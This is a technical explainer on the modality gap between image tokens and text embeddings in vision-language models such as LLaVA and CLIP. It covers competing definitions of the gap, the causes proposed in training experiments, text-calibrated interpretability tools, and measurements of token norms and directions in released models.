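# The modality gap between image tokens and text token embeddings in vision-language models

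## How an image becomes vectors that a language model reads

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Developers usually build one by attaching a second network to a language model that already works on text alone. The second network turns pictures into vectors (lists of numbers) of the size that the language model takes as input. The language model stores one such vector for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Picture vectors and text vectors enter the model in the same sequence, but they tend to differ in direction, in length and in how they cluster. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of input, such as text or images. They use the same name for a related separation in CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors.

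Much of what researchers know about how language models work internally comes from methods that use text as their reference. Some of these methods give poor results on images, and the modality gap is the obvious possible cause. The findings conflict, though, partly because researchers define "gap" differently and partly because the methods depend on different properties of a vector. Both problems are easier to work through using one specific model as an example.

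### One picture in LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) and version 1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The model is old and small by present standards, but its parts are public and simple, and researchers still study the LLaVA family. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), a study of where vision-language models' errors come from, takes its worked examples from LLaVA. Newer models mostly keep the same scheme and add more elaborate image preprocessing, connectors and training stages, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues note in *LatentLens* (2026).

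LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, which is CLIP's image network, divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix to produce a vector, then passes the 576 vectors through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In these layers, each patch's vector can draw on every other patch, so the final vector for a patch of a cat's ear may also carry information about the rest of the cat. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

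CLIP's training compares captions with one summary vector per picture, whereas LLaVA takes the patch vectors. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Liu and colleagues got their best score from LLaVA alone, 90.92%, by taking the patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer. With the last layer, LLaVA scored 89.96%. They guessed that the last layer holds more global and abstract properties of the picture. Because LLaVA uses different vectors, a gap in CLIP's shared space need not carry over to it in the same form.

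Next comes the projector, a small trained network that maps each patch vector $v_i$ to the language model's input size:

$$p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets, and GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones. The result $p_i$ is an image token, a vector that goes where a word's vector would go. In the 13-billion-parameter version it has 5,120 components, so a 576 × 1,024 array becomes a 576 × 5,120 array, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The original LLaVA used a single matrix, $p_i = W v_i$. Adding the second layer modestly raised the score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about pictures, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2 points.

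The route for text is much simpler. A tokenizer splits the prompt into vocabulary entries $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and the model looks each one up in its embedding matrix $E$, a table with one row per entry:

$$e_t = E[y_t]$$

This row is the text embedding, and "cat" gets the same row in every sentence. The text route can only ever produce as many different vectors as the table has rows, while the projector can produce a new vector for every patch of every picture. The language model then receives both sets as one sequence:

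$$X = [p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_T]$$

### What the training rewards

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of pictures and captions (558,000 for version 1.5). The input holds the picture and an instruction to describe it briefly. For a caption with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the loss is

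$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{instruction}, \text{image})$$

and each term is small when the model gives the next correct caption token a high probability. The correction passes back through the frozen language model to the projector's weights, the only numbers that change. In the second stage they trained the projector and the language model together on instructions and answers, with the same kind of loss over the answers. Skipping the first stage cost 5.11 points on ScienceQA.

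An image token affects this loss only through the probabilities of later words. LLaVA's loss has no term that forces image tokens to resemble text embeddings, such as $\lambda \sum_i \min_j \lVert p_i - e_j \rVert^2$, which would penalize the distance from each image token to the closest text embedding. Liu and colleagues write that the first stage can align image features with the model's word embedding, but the loss does not guarantee it. They also describe the stage as training a "compatible visual tokenizer" for the frozen language model, which fits the loss better, since "compatible" need only mean that the model can use the vectors.

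Training could still make image vectors resemble word embeddings as a by-product. At the start of the first stage, the language model has only processed text, so vectors close to familiar words would be an easy way to get information into it. But language models also respond to input vectors that match no word. Soft prompts, which developers optimise directly as input vectors to make a model do a task, are one example. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) put the projector's outputs in the same class in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. Krojer and colleagues dispute how unreadable those outputs are.

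They trained only the projector for nine pairs of encoder and language model, keeping everything else frozen. An automatic judge gave the resulting captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for the released model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. A frozen language model can therefore use image tokens, whether or not they resemble words. In LLaVA's second stage, image tokens have even less need to resemble words, because the language model's weights can adapt to the projector's output. Whether a given model's image tokens do resemble words has to be measured, since neither stage settles it.

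### Four quantities called "the gap"

A paper that reports a modality gap may be reporting any of four things. One is the distance between means: average the image tokens to get $\mu_{\text{img}}$, average the text embeddings to get $\mu_{\text{txt}}$, and take the length of the mean offset $\delta = \mu_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{txt}}$. Another is the angle, usually given as cosine similarity,

$$\cos(p, e) = \frac{p \cdot e}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

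which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some authors compare lengths through the ratio of norms, $\lVert p \rVert / \lVert e \rVert$; in LLaVA-1.5 it is large, since Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured average norms of about 40 for image tokens and 1.08 for text embeddings. Others look up the text embedding with the highest cosine similarity to an image token and check whether that word fits the patch. The lookup is geometry, but the check calls for a judge of meaning, human or automatic.

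These can differ even in a simple example. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "cat" = (1, 0, 0) and "sky" = (0, 1, 0). Three hypothetical models each turn a picture with one cat patch and one sky patch into two image tokens.

| Model | Cat patch | Sky patch | Distance between means | Angle to nearest word | Ratio of norms | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (40, 4, 0) | (4, 40, 0) | 30.4 | 5.7° | 40.2 | right |
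| B | (0.1, 0, 1) | (0, 0.1, 1) | 1.2 | 84.3° | 1.0 | right |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0° | 1.0 | wrong |

The only problem with Model A's tokens is that they are far too long. Model B's have the right length but share a large component along an axis that no word uses. They form a narrow cone, meaning that they all point in roughly the same direction, which is almost perpendicular to both words. The small remainder still ranks "cat" above "sky" for the cat patch, with scores of 0.1 and 0. That margin is enough with two words, but in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, some unrelated word could easily score higher. Model C's tokens have the right geometry, but every patch has the wrong label.

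Closing one gap does not necessarily close another. For example, subtracting the mean offset from model B's tokens makes the distance between the means zero but leaves the cat patch 39° away from "cat".

### Inside the language model

The language model is a transformer, a network that keeps one running vector for each position in the sequence and adds to it at every layer. For position $i$ the running vector starts as the input, $h_i^{(0)} = p_i$ or $e_i$, and then

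$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $f$ from a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention only looks backwards, to the same position and earlier ones. *Encoded but Unused* draws the consequence that the vectors at image positions depend on the image and never on the question. That holds when the picture comes first, as it does in the sequence above, though the original LLaVA's training put the picture before or after the first question at random.

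Most current language models use the pre-norm design. It rescales what goes into a layer's computation $F$ and leaves the residual stream itself alone:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2 / D + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

A common choice of normalisation is RMSNorm, $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot x / \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2 + \epsilon}$, where $D$ is the number of components, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $g$ is a learned scale for each component, and $\odot$ is component-by-component multiplication. RMSNorm turns (40, 4, 0) and (4, 0.4, 0) into practically the same vector. A pre-norm layer therefore computes its update from direction alone, while the difference in length stays in the residual stream and passes to the next layer. In the older post-norm design, $h^{(l+1)} =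 \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)} + F(h^{(l)}))$, the normalisation acts on the sum and would remove most of a difference in length at the first layer. Developers prefer pre-norm because deep networks train more easily with it, but Li and colleagues explain that it also tends to make norms grow with depth. They attribute the large norms of image tokens to this growth, since modern vision encoders are themselves deep pre-norm networks.

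Text token embeddings are a finite set of points in a space of thousands of dimensions. They do not form a manifold, which is a smooth surface, so the common description of image tokens as lying "off the text manifold" is loose. Almost every vector lies off this set of points, including the average of "cat" and "kitten". Text also leaves these points after one layer, when the vector at "cat" becomes its text embedding plus updates that depend on the words before it. The changes accumulate over later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift, and the documentation of the accompanying *Tuned Lens* software describes representations that may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer.

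An image token can be far from every text input embedding and still lie near the vectors that words have in some middle layer, as Krojer and colleagues report for the models they studied. The claim that image tokens are far from text is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the comparison is with the input embeddings or with the vectors of words in context at a particular layer.

### The tools and their formulas

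Five methods for reading activations (the vectors inside a running model) matter most here. Each is a text-calibrated tool if its reference vectors, weights or thresholds come from text alone. Below, $h$ is a residual-stream vector at some layer and position.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, passes $h$ through the model's output layer as though no further layers followed. With $u_j$ for the output vector of vocabulary entry $j$, the score and the resulting probability are

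$$s_j = u_j \cdot h, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

and many implementations apply the model's final normalisation to $h$ first. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this probability to find the words that a model associates with each patch. At the last layer of a text position, the calculation gives the model's actual prediction of the next token. At an image position it gives a prediction that LLaVA's training never graded, because the loss covers only the tokens of captions and answers.

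The embedding lens instead compares $h$ with each embedding $e_j$ in the input table, using cosine similarity $s_j = \cos(h, e_j)$, and returns the words with the highest scores. The rationale is that the projector learned to produce inputs that work alongside text embeddings.

For the contextual lens, the researcher runs the language model on a large collection of sentences and stores reference vectors $r_{s,t}^{(m)}$, each the vector at layer $m$ of token $t$ in sentence $s$. The lens returns the token with the highest $\cos(h, r_{s,t}^{(m)})$ along with its sentence, for example the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The match can come from a different layer than $h$. Krojer and colleagues built their store from about three million captions and eight layers, with at most 20 contexts per vocabulary entry.

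A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary. In its standard form it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ accurate. The second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero, so that each activation becomes a sum of a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

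A linear probe detects one property. It computes $s = w \cdot h + b$ and classifies the property as present when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Krojer and colleagues remark that the logit and embedding lenses are in effect unsupervised probes that use the model's own matrices instead of learned probe weights.

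Cosine similarity ignores length, so the embedding lens would show no error in model A in the table. In the logit lens without normalisation, lengthening $h$ multiplies every score by the same factor, which keeps their order but makes the probabilities more extreme. Length can reverse a probe's result. For example, a "cat" probe with $w$ = (1, 0, 0), $b$ = 0 and $\tau$ = 0.5 separates the two words perfectly, but it wrongly detects a cat in model A's sky patch, which scores 4, and misses the cat in model B's cat patch, which scores 0.1. The embedding lens labels both patches correctly.

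Anyone overseeing a deployed model wants such tools to work on images, because a harmful instruction can arrive in a screenshot as easily as in typed text. A monitor that is accurate only on typed text could miss an instruction in a screenshot.

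## Training experiments on why CLIP separates images from text

CLIP is well suited to testing what causes the separation because researchers can train small versions of it from scratch and change one suspected cause at a time. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described the separation in CLIP and named it the modality gap. CLIP's image and text encoders share no weights. Each turns its input into one summary vector, which CLIP rescales to length 1, so image and caption vectors can differ only in direction. Whether LLaVA inherits this gap is a separate question.

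### The loss leaves room for an offset

CLIP trains on batches of $N$ matched pictures and captions. With $x_i$ for the vector of picture $i$ and $y_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, the image-to-text half of its contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The text-to-image half swaps the roles of pictures and captions, and training minimises the average of the two. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that ends at 0.01 in CLIP, and dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences in similarity. For a single picture the loss splits into two terms:

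$$\ell_i = -\frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\tau} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)$$

The first term pulls the picture towards its own caption, and the second pushes it away from the captions in the batch, mainly the closest ones. Neither term compares pictures with pictures or captions with captions.

Adding the same number to all of a picture's similarities changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so the loss stays the same. A gap can therefore exist at no cost. Take a hypothetical CLIP without a gap, with picture vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_j$. Give every vector one extra component, $a$ for pictures and $-a$ for captions, and shrink the rest to keep the length at 1:

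$$x_i = \left(\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_i,\; a\right), \quad y_j = \left(\sqrt{1-a^2}\,v_j,\; -a\right), \quad x_i \cdot y_j = (1-a^2)\,u_i \cdot v_j - a^2$$

The term $-a^2$ is the same for every caption, so the ranking of captions for each picture doesn't change. The factor $1-a^2$ shrinks the differences between similarities, but lowering the temperature by the same factor restores the original loss. With $a = 0.41$, the means of the two sets are 0.82 apart, the distance that Liang and colleagues measured in the real CLIP. The temperature then has to be only 17% lower. This leaves open why training ends with an offset when the same ranking is available without one.

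### Starting in separate cones

Liang and colleagues traced the gap back to untrained networks. They took 5,000 photographs and their human-written captions from the MSCOCO dataset and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs from the same encoder. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average about 0. With random weights, the average was 0.99 for a ResNet (an older type of image network), 0.72 for an image transformer and 0.67 for a text transformer, so each encoder's outputs form a narrow cone before training. The cones remain after training but are wider, with averages of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51 respectively.

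The cones come from the nonlinear functions between layers. After ReLU, for example, no component is negative, so the terms in the dot product of two outputs can't cancel each other. If two perpendicular vectors go through a wide layer of random weights followed by ReLU, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.32, and a second such layer raises it to about 0.49. Liang and colleagues proved that a random layer of this kind very probably raises the similarity of two inputs unless they are already nearly parallel. When they removed the nonlinear functions from their simulated networks, the effect almost disappeared.

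The cone that an encoder's embeddings occupy depends on its random initial weights. One architecture, initialised 25 times and fed the same data, produced 25 distinct clusters of embeddings. CLIP's two encoders therefore start with their embeddings in separate cones, and would do so even if both encoded images.

To find out why training does not bring the cones together, Liang and colleagues moved all picture vectors and all caption vectors of the trained CLIP towards each other along the difference between their means, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the sets approached each other. At higher temperatures, it no longer rose. When they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, the distance between the means also shrank steadily as the temperature went up. The shift is a crude test because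 it moves every vector in a set by the same amount, whereas training can move each one separately.

Liang and colleagues also trained CLIP from scratch on MSCOCO with two initializations, which is better evidence. With the usual initialization, the distance between the mean image and text vectors went from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, which reduced the distance to 0.04, and training increased it to 0.75. The initial separation between the cones accounts for some of the usual final distance, but training produces more than half of that distance without it. Later papers sometimes present a gap that develops from a gapless start as evidence against Liang and colleagues, who had already reported one themselves.

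### Captions that leave things out

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) also saw a gap develop when training started without one, and they concluded that the cones cannot be the main cause. They attribute the gap to the data, because a picture holds more information than its caption. The image encoder cannot predict whether the caption will mention, say, the colour of a car, so even a perfect encoder could not match every caption vector exactly. Once the matched pairs are as close as incomplete captions allow, training can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Each of those pairs consists of a picture and a caption, so this pushes the two sets of vectors away from each other.

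One experiment tested whether the gap depends on how much of the image the caption describes. It used synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The images stayed the same across runs, but the captions named the digit and a chosen number of its attributes. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap and the higher the accuracy. With complete captions, training closed a gap that had been large at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the loss simply preserves the separate cones in which image and text embeddings begin.

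Real captions are never complete, so an experiment on real data can only remove more information from them. Three CLIP models were trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million web images with captions, using full captions, half of each caption or a quarter. The gap was smaller in models trained on more of each caption.

In another experiment, they took two copies of the model trained on full captions and fine-tuned them on quarter captions, which should make their predictions less certain. They let the temperature change in one copy and froze it in the other. Both reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the copy with the frozen temperature developed a clearly larger gap. This is expected from the formula above, because an offset shrinks the differences between similarities just as a higher temperature does. Schrodi and colleagues add that changes to the vectors can adjust the uncertainty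 for each picture separately, while the temperature applies to all pictures at once.

The geometry of released models also resembles the one-component example. In CLIP, most components have nearly the same average for pictures and captions, but a few differ greatly, and two components are enough to separate the sets perfectly. Schrodi and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that the offset is perpendicular to the directions the vectors span.

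### Two encoders that both read pictures

The gap can appear even when both encoders receive the same input, which suggests that incomplete captions are not the whole cause. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, aligned the two at the start and trained them on 2,048 pairs of identical pictures. After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss was zero, and a linear classifier identified which encoder produced a held-out vector with 100% accuracy, up from 50% before training. They proposed the name "contrastive gap" because the separation doesn't require a second modality. In three dimensions, the same loss closed the gap on 1,000 real pictures and captions. They argue that in high dimensions it leaves the vectors in a small part of the available space.

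However, the distance between means in the two-encoder experiment was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 in CLIP. The sets do not mix, but the gap hardly exists here if it is defined as a distance.

*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, July 2026) suggests that temperature causes much of the separation. Mager and colleagues trained two small image transformers from identical starting weights on differently rotated, cropped and noisy versions of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' mean embeddings ended up 0.75 apart, and a classifier could always tell which encoder an embedding came from. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier was close to guessing. Only the temperature changed between these runs. Mager and colleagues had hypothesized that temperature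 was not the cause, and their results contradict part of that hypothesis.

They explain the effect by looking at what happens to the loss at very low temperatures, where the largest similarity dominates the sum:

$$\ell_i \approx \frac{\max_j\,(x_i \cdot y_j) - x_i \cdot y_i}{\tau}$$

This is zero when the picture's own caption ranks first. Otherwise it is the top-ranked caption's similarity to the picture minus the correct caption's similarity, multiplied by 100 at CLIP's temperature. If the encoders cannot correct the ranking, they can still lower the loss by making all the similarities more alike.

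Suppose ten pictures each have two candidate captions. For nine of them, the right caption's similarity to the picture is 0.1 higher than the wrong caption's, and for the tenth it is 0.1 lower. At a temperature of 0.01, the average loss is 1.00, and halving all the differences lowers it to 0.51. At a temperature of 1, halving them raises the loss from 0.654 to 0.673. An offset with $a = 0.71$ halves the differences in this way.

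This partly reconciles the rival accounts, because each involves errors that the encoders cannot correct. Incomplete captions cause such errors in Schrodi and colleagues' data, and random distortions of the digits plausibly do so in Mager and colleagues' own data. Liang and colleagues simulated six pairs of vectors and found a barrier to closing the gap only while two of the pairs were mismatched. Fahim and colleagues used identical pictures, which left no errors, and this may be why the means barely moved apart.

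The analysis does not fully explain why the encoders separate pictures from captions. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, and the encoders could also make those differences small by crowding pictures and captions into one shared cone. It is also unexplained why CLIP's temperature settles at 0.01, the lowest value its training allows. Mager and colleagues held the temperature fixed in the digit runs, but CLIP learns its temperature and could raise it if softer predictions lowered the loss.

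### Whether closing the gap improves accuracy

Researchers usually judge CLIP by two tasks. In retrieval, it finds the caption that belongs to a picture, or the picture that belongs to a caption. In zero-shot classification, it picks the sentence closest to a picture, such as "a photo of a dog", without any training on the classes. Both tasks depend on rankings, which an offset between image and text embeddings can leave unchanged, so closing the gap may not help.

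The earliest results were mixed. Liang and colleagues shifted the vectors of a trained CLIP to change the size of the gap. Widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) from 90.1% to 90.8%. Narrowing it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 67.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite photographs. These gains are slightly overstated because they come from the best settings in a range of shifts. Fahim and colleagues cite this work as showing that a smaller gap can improve performance, while Schrodi and colleagues cite it as showing that closing the gap generally hurts performance.

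Schrodi and colleagues suggest that shifts achieve so little because the image and caption vectors rank neighbouring classes differently, which a uniform shift cannot correct. They ranked each class's neighbours by image vectors and again by caption vectors, then counted the pairs of neighbours whose order differed. About half did for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and for CLIP on every dataset except CIFAR-10, the same as for two unrelated rankings. Setting the components with the largest offsets to zero also closed the gap, but accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) likewise notes that narrowing the gap after training may lower performance.

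Comparing released models does not show whether the gap affects accuracy either. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better accuracy, if the two were related at all. Model size and the amount of training data had stronger links to accuracy. Once they controlled for such factors, models with smaller gaps seemed to do better, but this is still a correlation.

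Changing the training gives a clearer test. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO with several losses. Their own variant swaps the picture and caption vectors for a fraction of the pairs in each batch, so some of the wrong answers for a picture are other pictures. An offset between pictures and captions would place those wrong answers closer to the picture than its own caption, so the offset now raises the loss. The table gives the distance between the mean picture and caption vectors, the share of pictures whose correct caption ranked first, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

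| Fine-tuning loss | Distance between means | Caption retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Loss of Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| Swapping 1% of pairs | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Swapping 50% of pairs | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The distance between means is a poor guide to accuracy here. Two of the models have the same distance, 0.12, but differ by more than ten points on ImageNet. Swapping 1% of the pairs beat the standard loss on all four classification sets tested, though those runs also started from a different temperature (0.02), which may account for some of the gain. The high temperature ruined retrieval but made the content of the vectors much easier to read with linear probes. Probes trained to list the objects in a picture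 improved from 18.2 to 70.5 in mean average precision (out of 100).

The studies disagree most directly about the loss function from Fahim and colleagues, which adds terms that pull matched pairs together and spread all vectors more evenly. Fahim and colleagues found that it cut the distance between the image and text means from 0.66 to 0.08 and raised average zero-shot accuracy, while retrieval stayed about the same or fell slightly. Mager and colleagues found that it scored below the standard loss on all four classification sets. Fahim and colleagues had replaced CLIP's final layer with a random, smaller one before fine-tuning, and their standard model reached only 13% on ImageNet, so their improvement may not carry over to a stronger model.

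The shift method gets its best results on medical data. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) took four frozen models, two of them trained on medical data, and moved their picture and text vectors toward each other in ten steps. They then joined each picture vector to its text vector and trained a linear classifier on the combined vectors, for tasks such as detecting eye disease from retinal photographs. Closing the gap partway improved the classifiers on all eight datasets, four of which were medical. Closing it completely sometimes reduced the gain slightly, mainly for the medical models on the retinal photographs.

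Restrepo and colleagues conclude that too large a gap is harmful. But a linear classifier with an adjustable threshold can cancel any constant shift, so the improvement must come from something else. The cause is probably either easier training or rescaling the vectors to length 1 after the shift, which spreads out a narrow cone. Their cones were very narrow. For example, the mean of CLIP's vectors for one set of retinal photographs had length 0.99, where 1 would mean that all the vectors were identical.

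In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (September 2026), Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders of different sizes, each from scratch on two datasets. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose as the text encoder grew, reached a peak and then fell. The distance between the image and text means did not follow accuracy. It mostly kept shrinking, with a small rise at the end for the largest image encoders. Two other quantities, the average squared distance between matched pairs and how evenly the image vectors spread out, together explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy among models left out of the fit. The datasets are small by CLIP's standards, and Char and colleagues warn that the decline in accuracy could disappear with more data.

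The distance between matched pairs contains the gap as one of its parts. With $\mu_{\text{img}}$, $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ and $\delta$ now referring to CLIP's picture and caption vectors, the average over matched pairs splits exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x - \mu_{\text{img}}) - (y - \mu_{\text{txt}}) \rVert^2$$

Closing the gap removes the first part, the offset between the two means, but leaves the second, which is the mismatch that remains when the means coincide. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned the model, the total fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but the second part rose from about 0.38 to 0.53, at least partly because their loss spreads all vectors more widely. Matched pairs were closer on average only because the offset was gone, which is consistent with retrieval not improving.

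## Measurements of image tokens inside released models

LLaVA takes its patch vectors from a stage before CLIP's shared space, and its text embeddings from a language model that was not used in CLIP's training, so the gap in CLIP does not simply carry over to LLaVA.

Even a constant offset in the patch vectors need not survive the projector. If every patch vector contained the same extra vector $c$, the projector's first step would compute

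$$W_1(v_i + c) + b_1 = W_1 v_i + (b_1 + W_1 c)$$

and training could cancel $W_1 c$ by adjusting $b_1$. The other learned offset, $b_2$, adds the same vector to every image token, so training could put the average image token anywhere, including exactly on the average text embedding. If the means are far apart inside the language model, then the projector's training either produced that distance or failed to remove it.

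Separation also appears with encoders that have no contrastive gap because they were never trained to match text. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, connected frozen language models to image, video and audio encoders of this kind, and the resulting tokens still pointed in very different directions from text tokens.

### Lengths

Li and colleagues measured norms in four released models on 1,000 examples from three benchmarks. The table gives means, with standard deviations where they reported them. The last column is the mean norm of the image tokens divided by that of the text embeddings.

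| Model | Encoder output | Image token | Text embedding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 ± 16.87 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 3,484 ± 3,883 | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 137.93 ± 34.43 | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 ± 4.58 | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Image tokens are longer than text embeddings in all four models, but the ratio of their lengths is about twelve times as large in Qwen-2.5-VL as in KimiVL. All the projectors except LLaVA's contain a normalisation layer, but the weights after that layer can lengthen the vectors again.

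The spread within a model is also large. In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation of the norms exceeds their mean, and since norms can't be negative, a minority of very long tokens must be pulling the mean up. For example, if 99% of tokens had norm 35 and 1% had norm 494, the mean and standard deviation would match the table. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the whole distribution for 5,000 pictures and captions from MSCOCO in *Beyond Semantics*. Image token norms ranged from about 10 to 1,000 and text embedding norms from about 0.3 to 1. Most image tokens were therefore ten to a hundred times as long as a text embedding, and the longest about a thousand times as long.

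Qi and colleagues report a mean text norm of 0.83, while Li and colleagues report 1.08 for LLaVA-1.5. They may have averaged differently, with one group counting every vocabulary entry once and the other counting common words more often. With a mean of 0.83, LLaVA's ratio of image norm to text norm would be 48 instead of 37.

The long vectors that vision encoders produce only partly explain the large norms of image tokens. Average norms were between 29 and 72 in the four encoders that Li and colleagues tested separately, but LLaVA's projector makes the vectors longer still. Shukor and Cord also found that norms rose substantially while they trained their own mapping modules with the encoder frozen.

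Ovis 2.5 represents images with a visual vocabulary, a table of vectors much like the text embedding matrix. These vectors have an average norm of 64.00, with a standard deviation of 0.71, while text embeddings have an average norm of 1.38. A visual vocabulary can therefore make image tokens uniform in length without making them as short as text embeddings. Li and colleagues think the norm of 64 comes from the encoder. A normalisation layer may have set it, since a vector with 4,096 components and a root mean square of 1 has a norm of exactly 64.

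They also suggest that multimodal training lengthens text embeddings to compensate for long image tokens, but the average length hardly changed. It went from 0.69 in Qwen2 to 0.68 in Qwen2-VL and, in a separate measurement, from 0.80 in Qwen2.5 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-VL. The clear exceptions in Qwen2-VL are the markers for the start and end of a picture, which have norms of 2.46 and 2.33, while no other vocabulary entry exceeds about 1.00. Even the 12% increase in Qwen2.5-VL is small when image tokens are 66 times as long as text embeddings.

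The difference in length does not always last through the whole language model, because text vectors grow as layers add to them. In Shukor and Cord's LLaVA variant, image tokens had the larger median norm only in the early layers. In their models trained on a single dataset, the difference persisted to the end, as it did in a LLaVA-style model that Li and colleagues trained. An update of a given size also changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, and Li and colleagues found that image tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens in all four models in the table. In Ovis 2.5, however, image and text tokens changed direction at similar rates despite a length ratio of 46.

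### Directions

Shukor and Cord provided the early evidence that image and text tokens occupy separate cones inside language models. Most of their models used Vicuna, a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, and a small trained network that turned each picture, video or sound into 10 tokens. They also studied variants of LLaVA-1.5. Their main measure averages the image tokens $p_i$ of an example and the text tokens $t_j$ separately, then compares the averages:

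$$\mathrm{SimAvg} = \cos(\bar{p}, \bar{t}\,), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i} p_i, \qquad \bar{t} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j} t_j$$

The averages of different images were very similar to one another, as were those of different texts. The similarity between image and text averages in the residual stream was only about 0.1 in Vicuna and 0.15 in a LLaVA variant. Images, videos and sounds also occupied separate cones, so the separation isn't specific to text.

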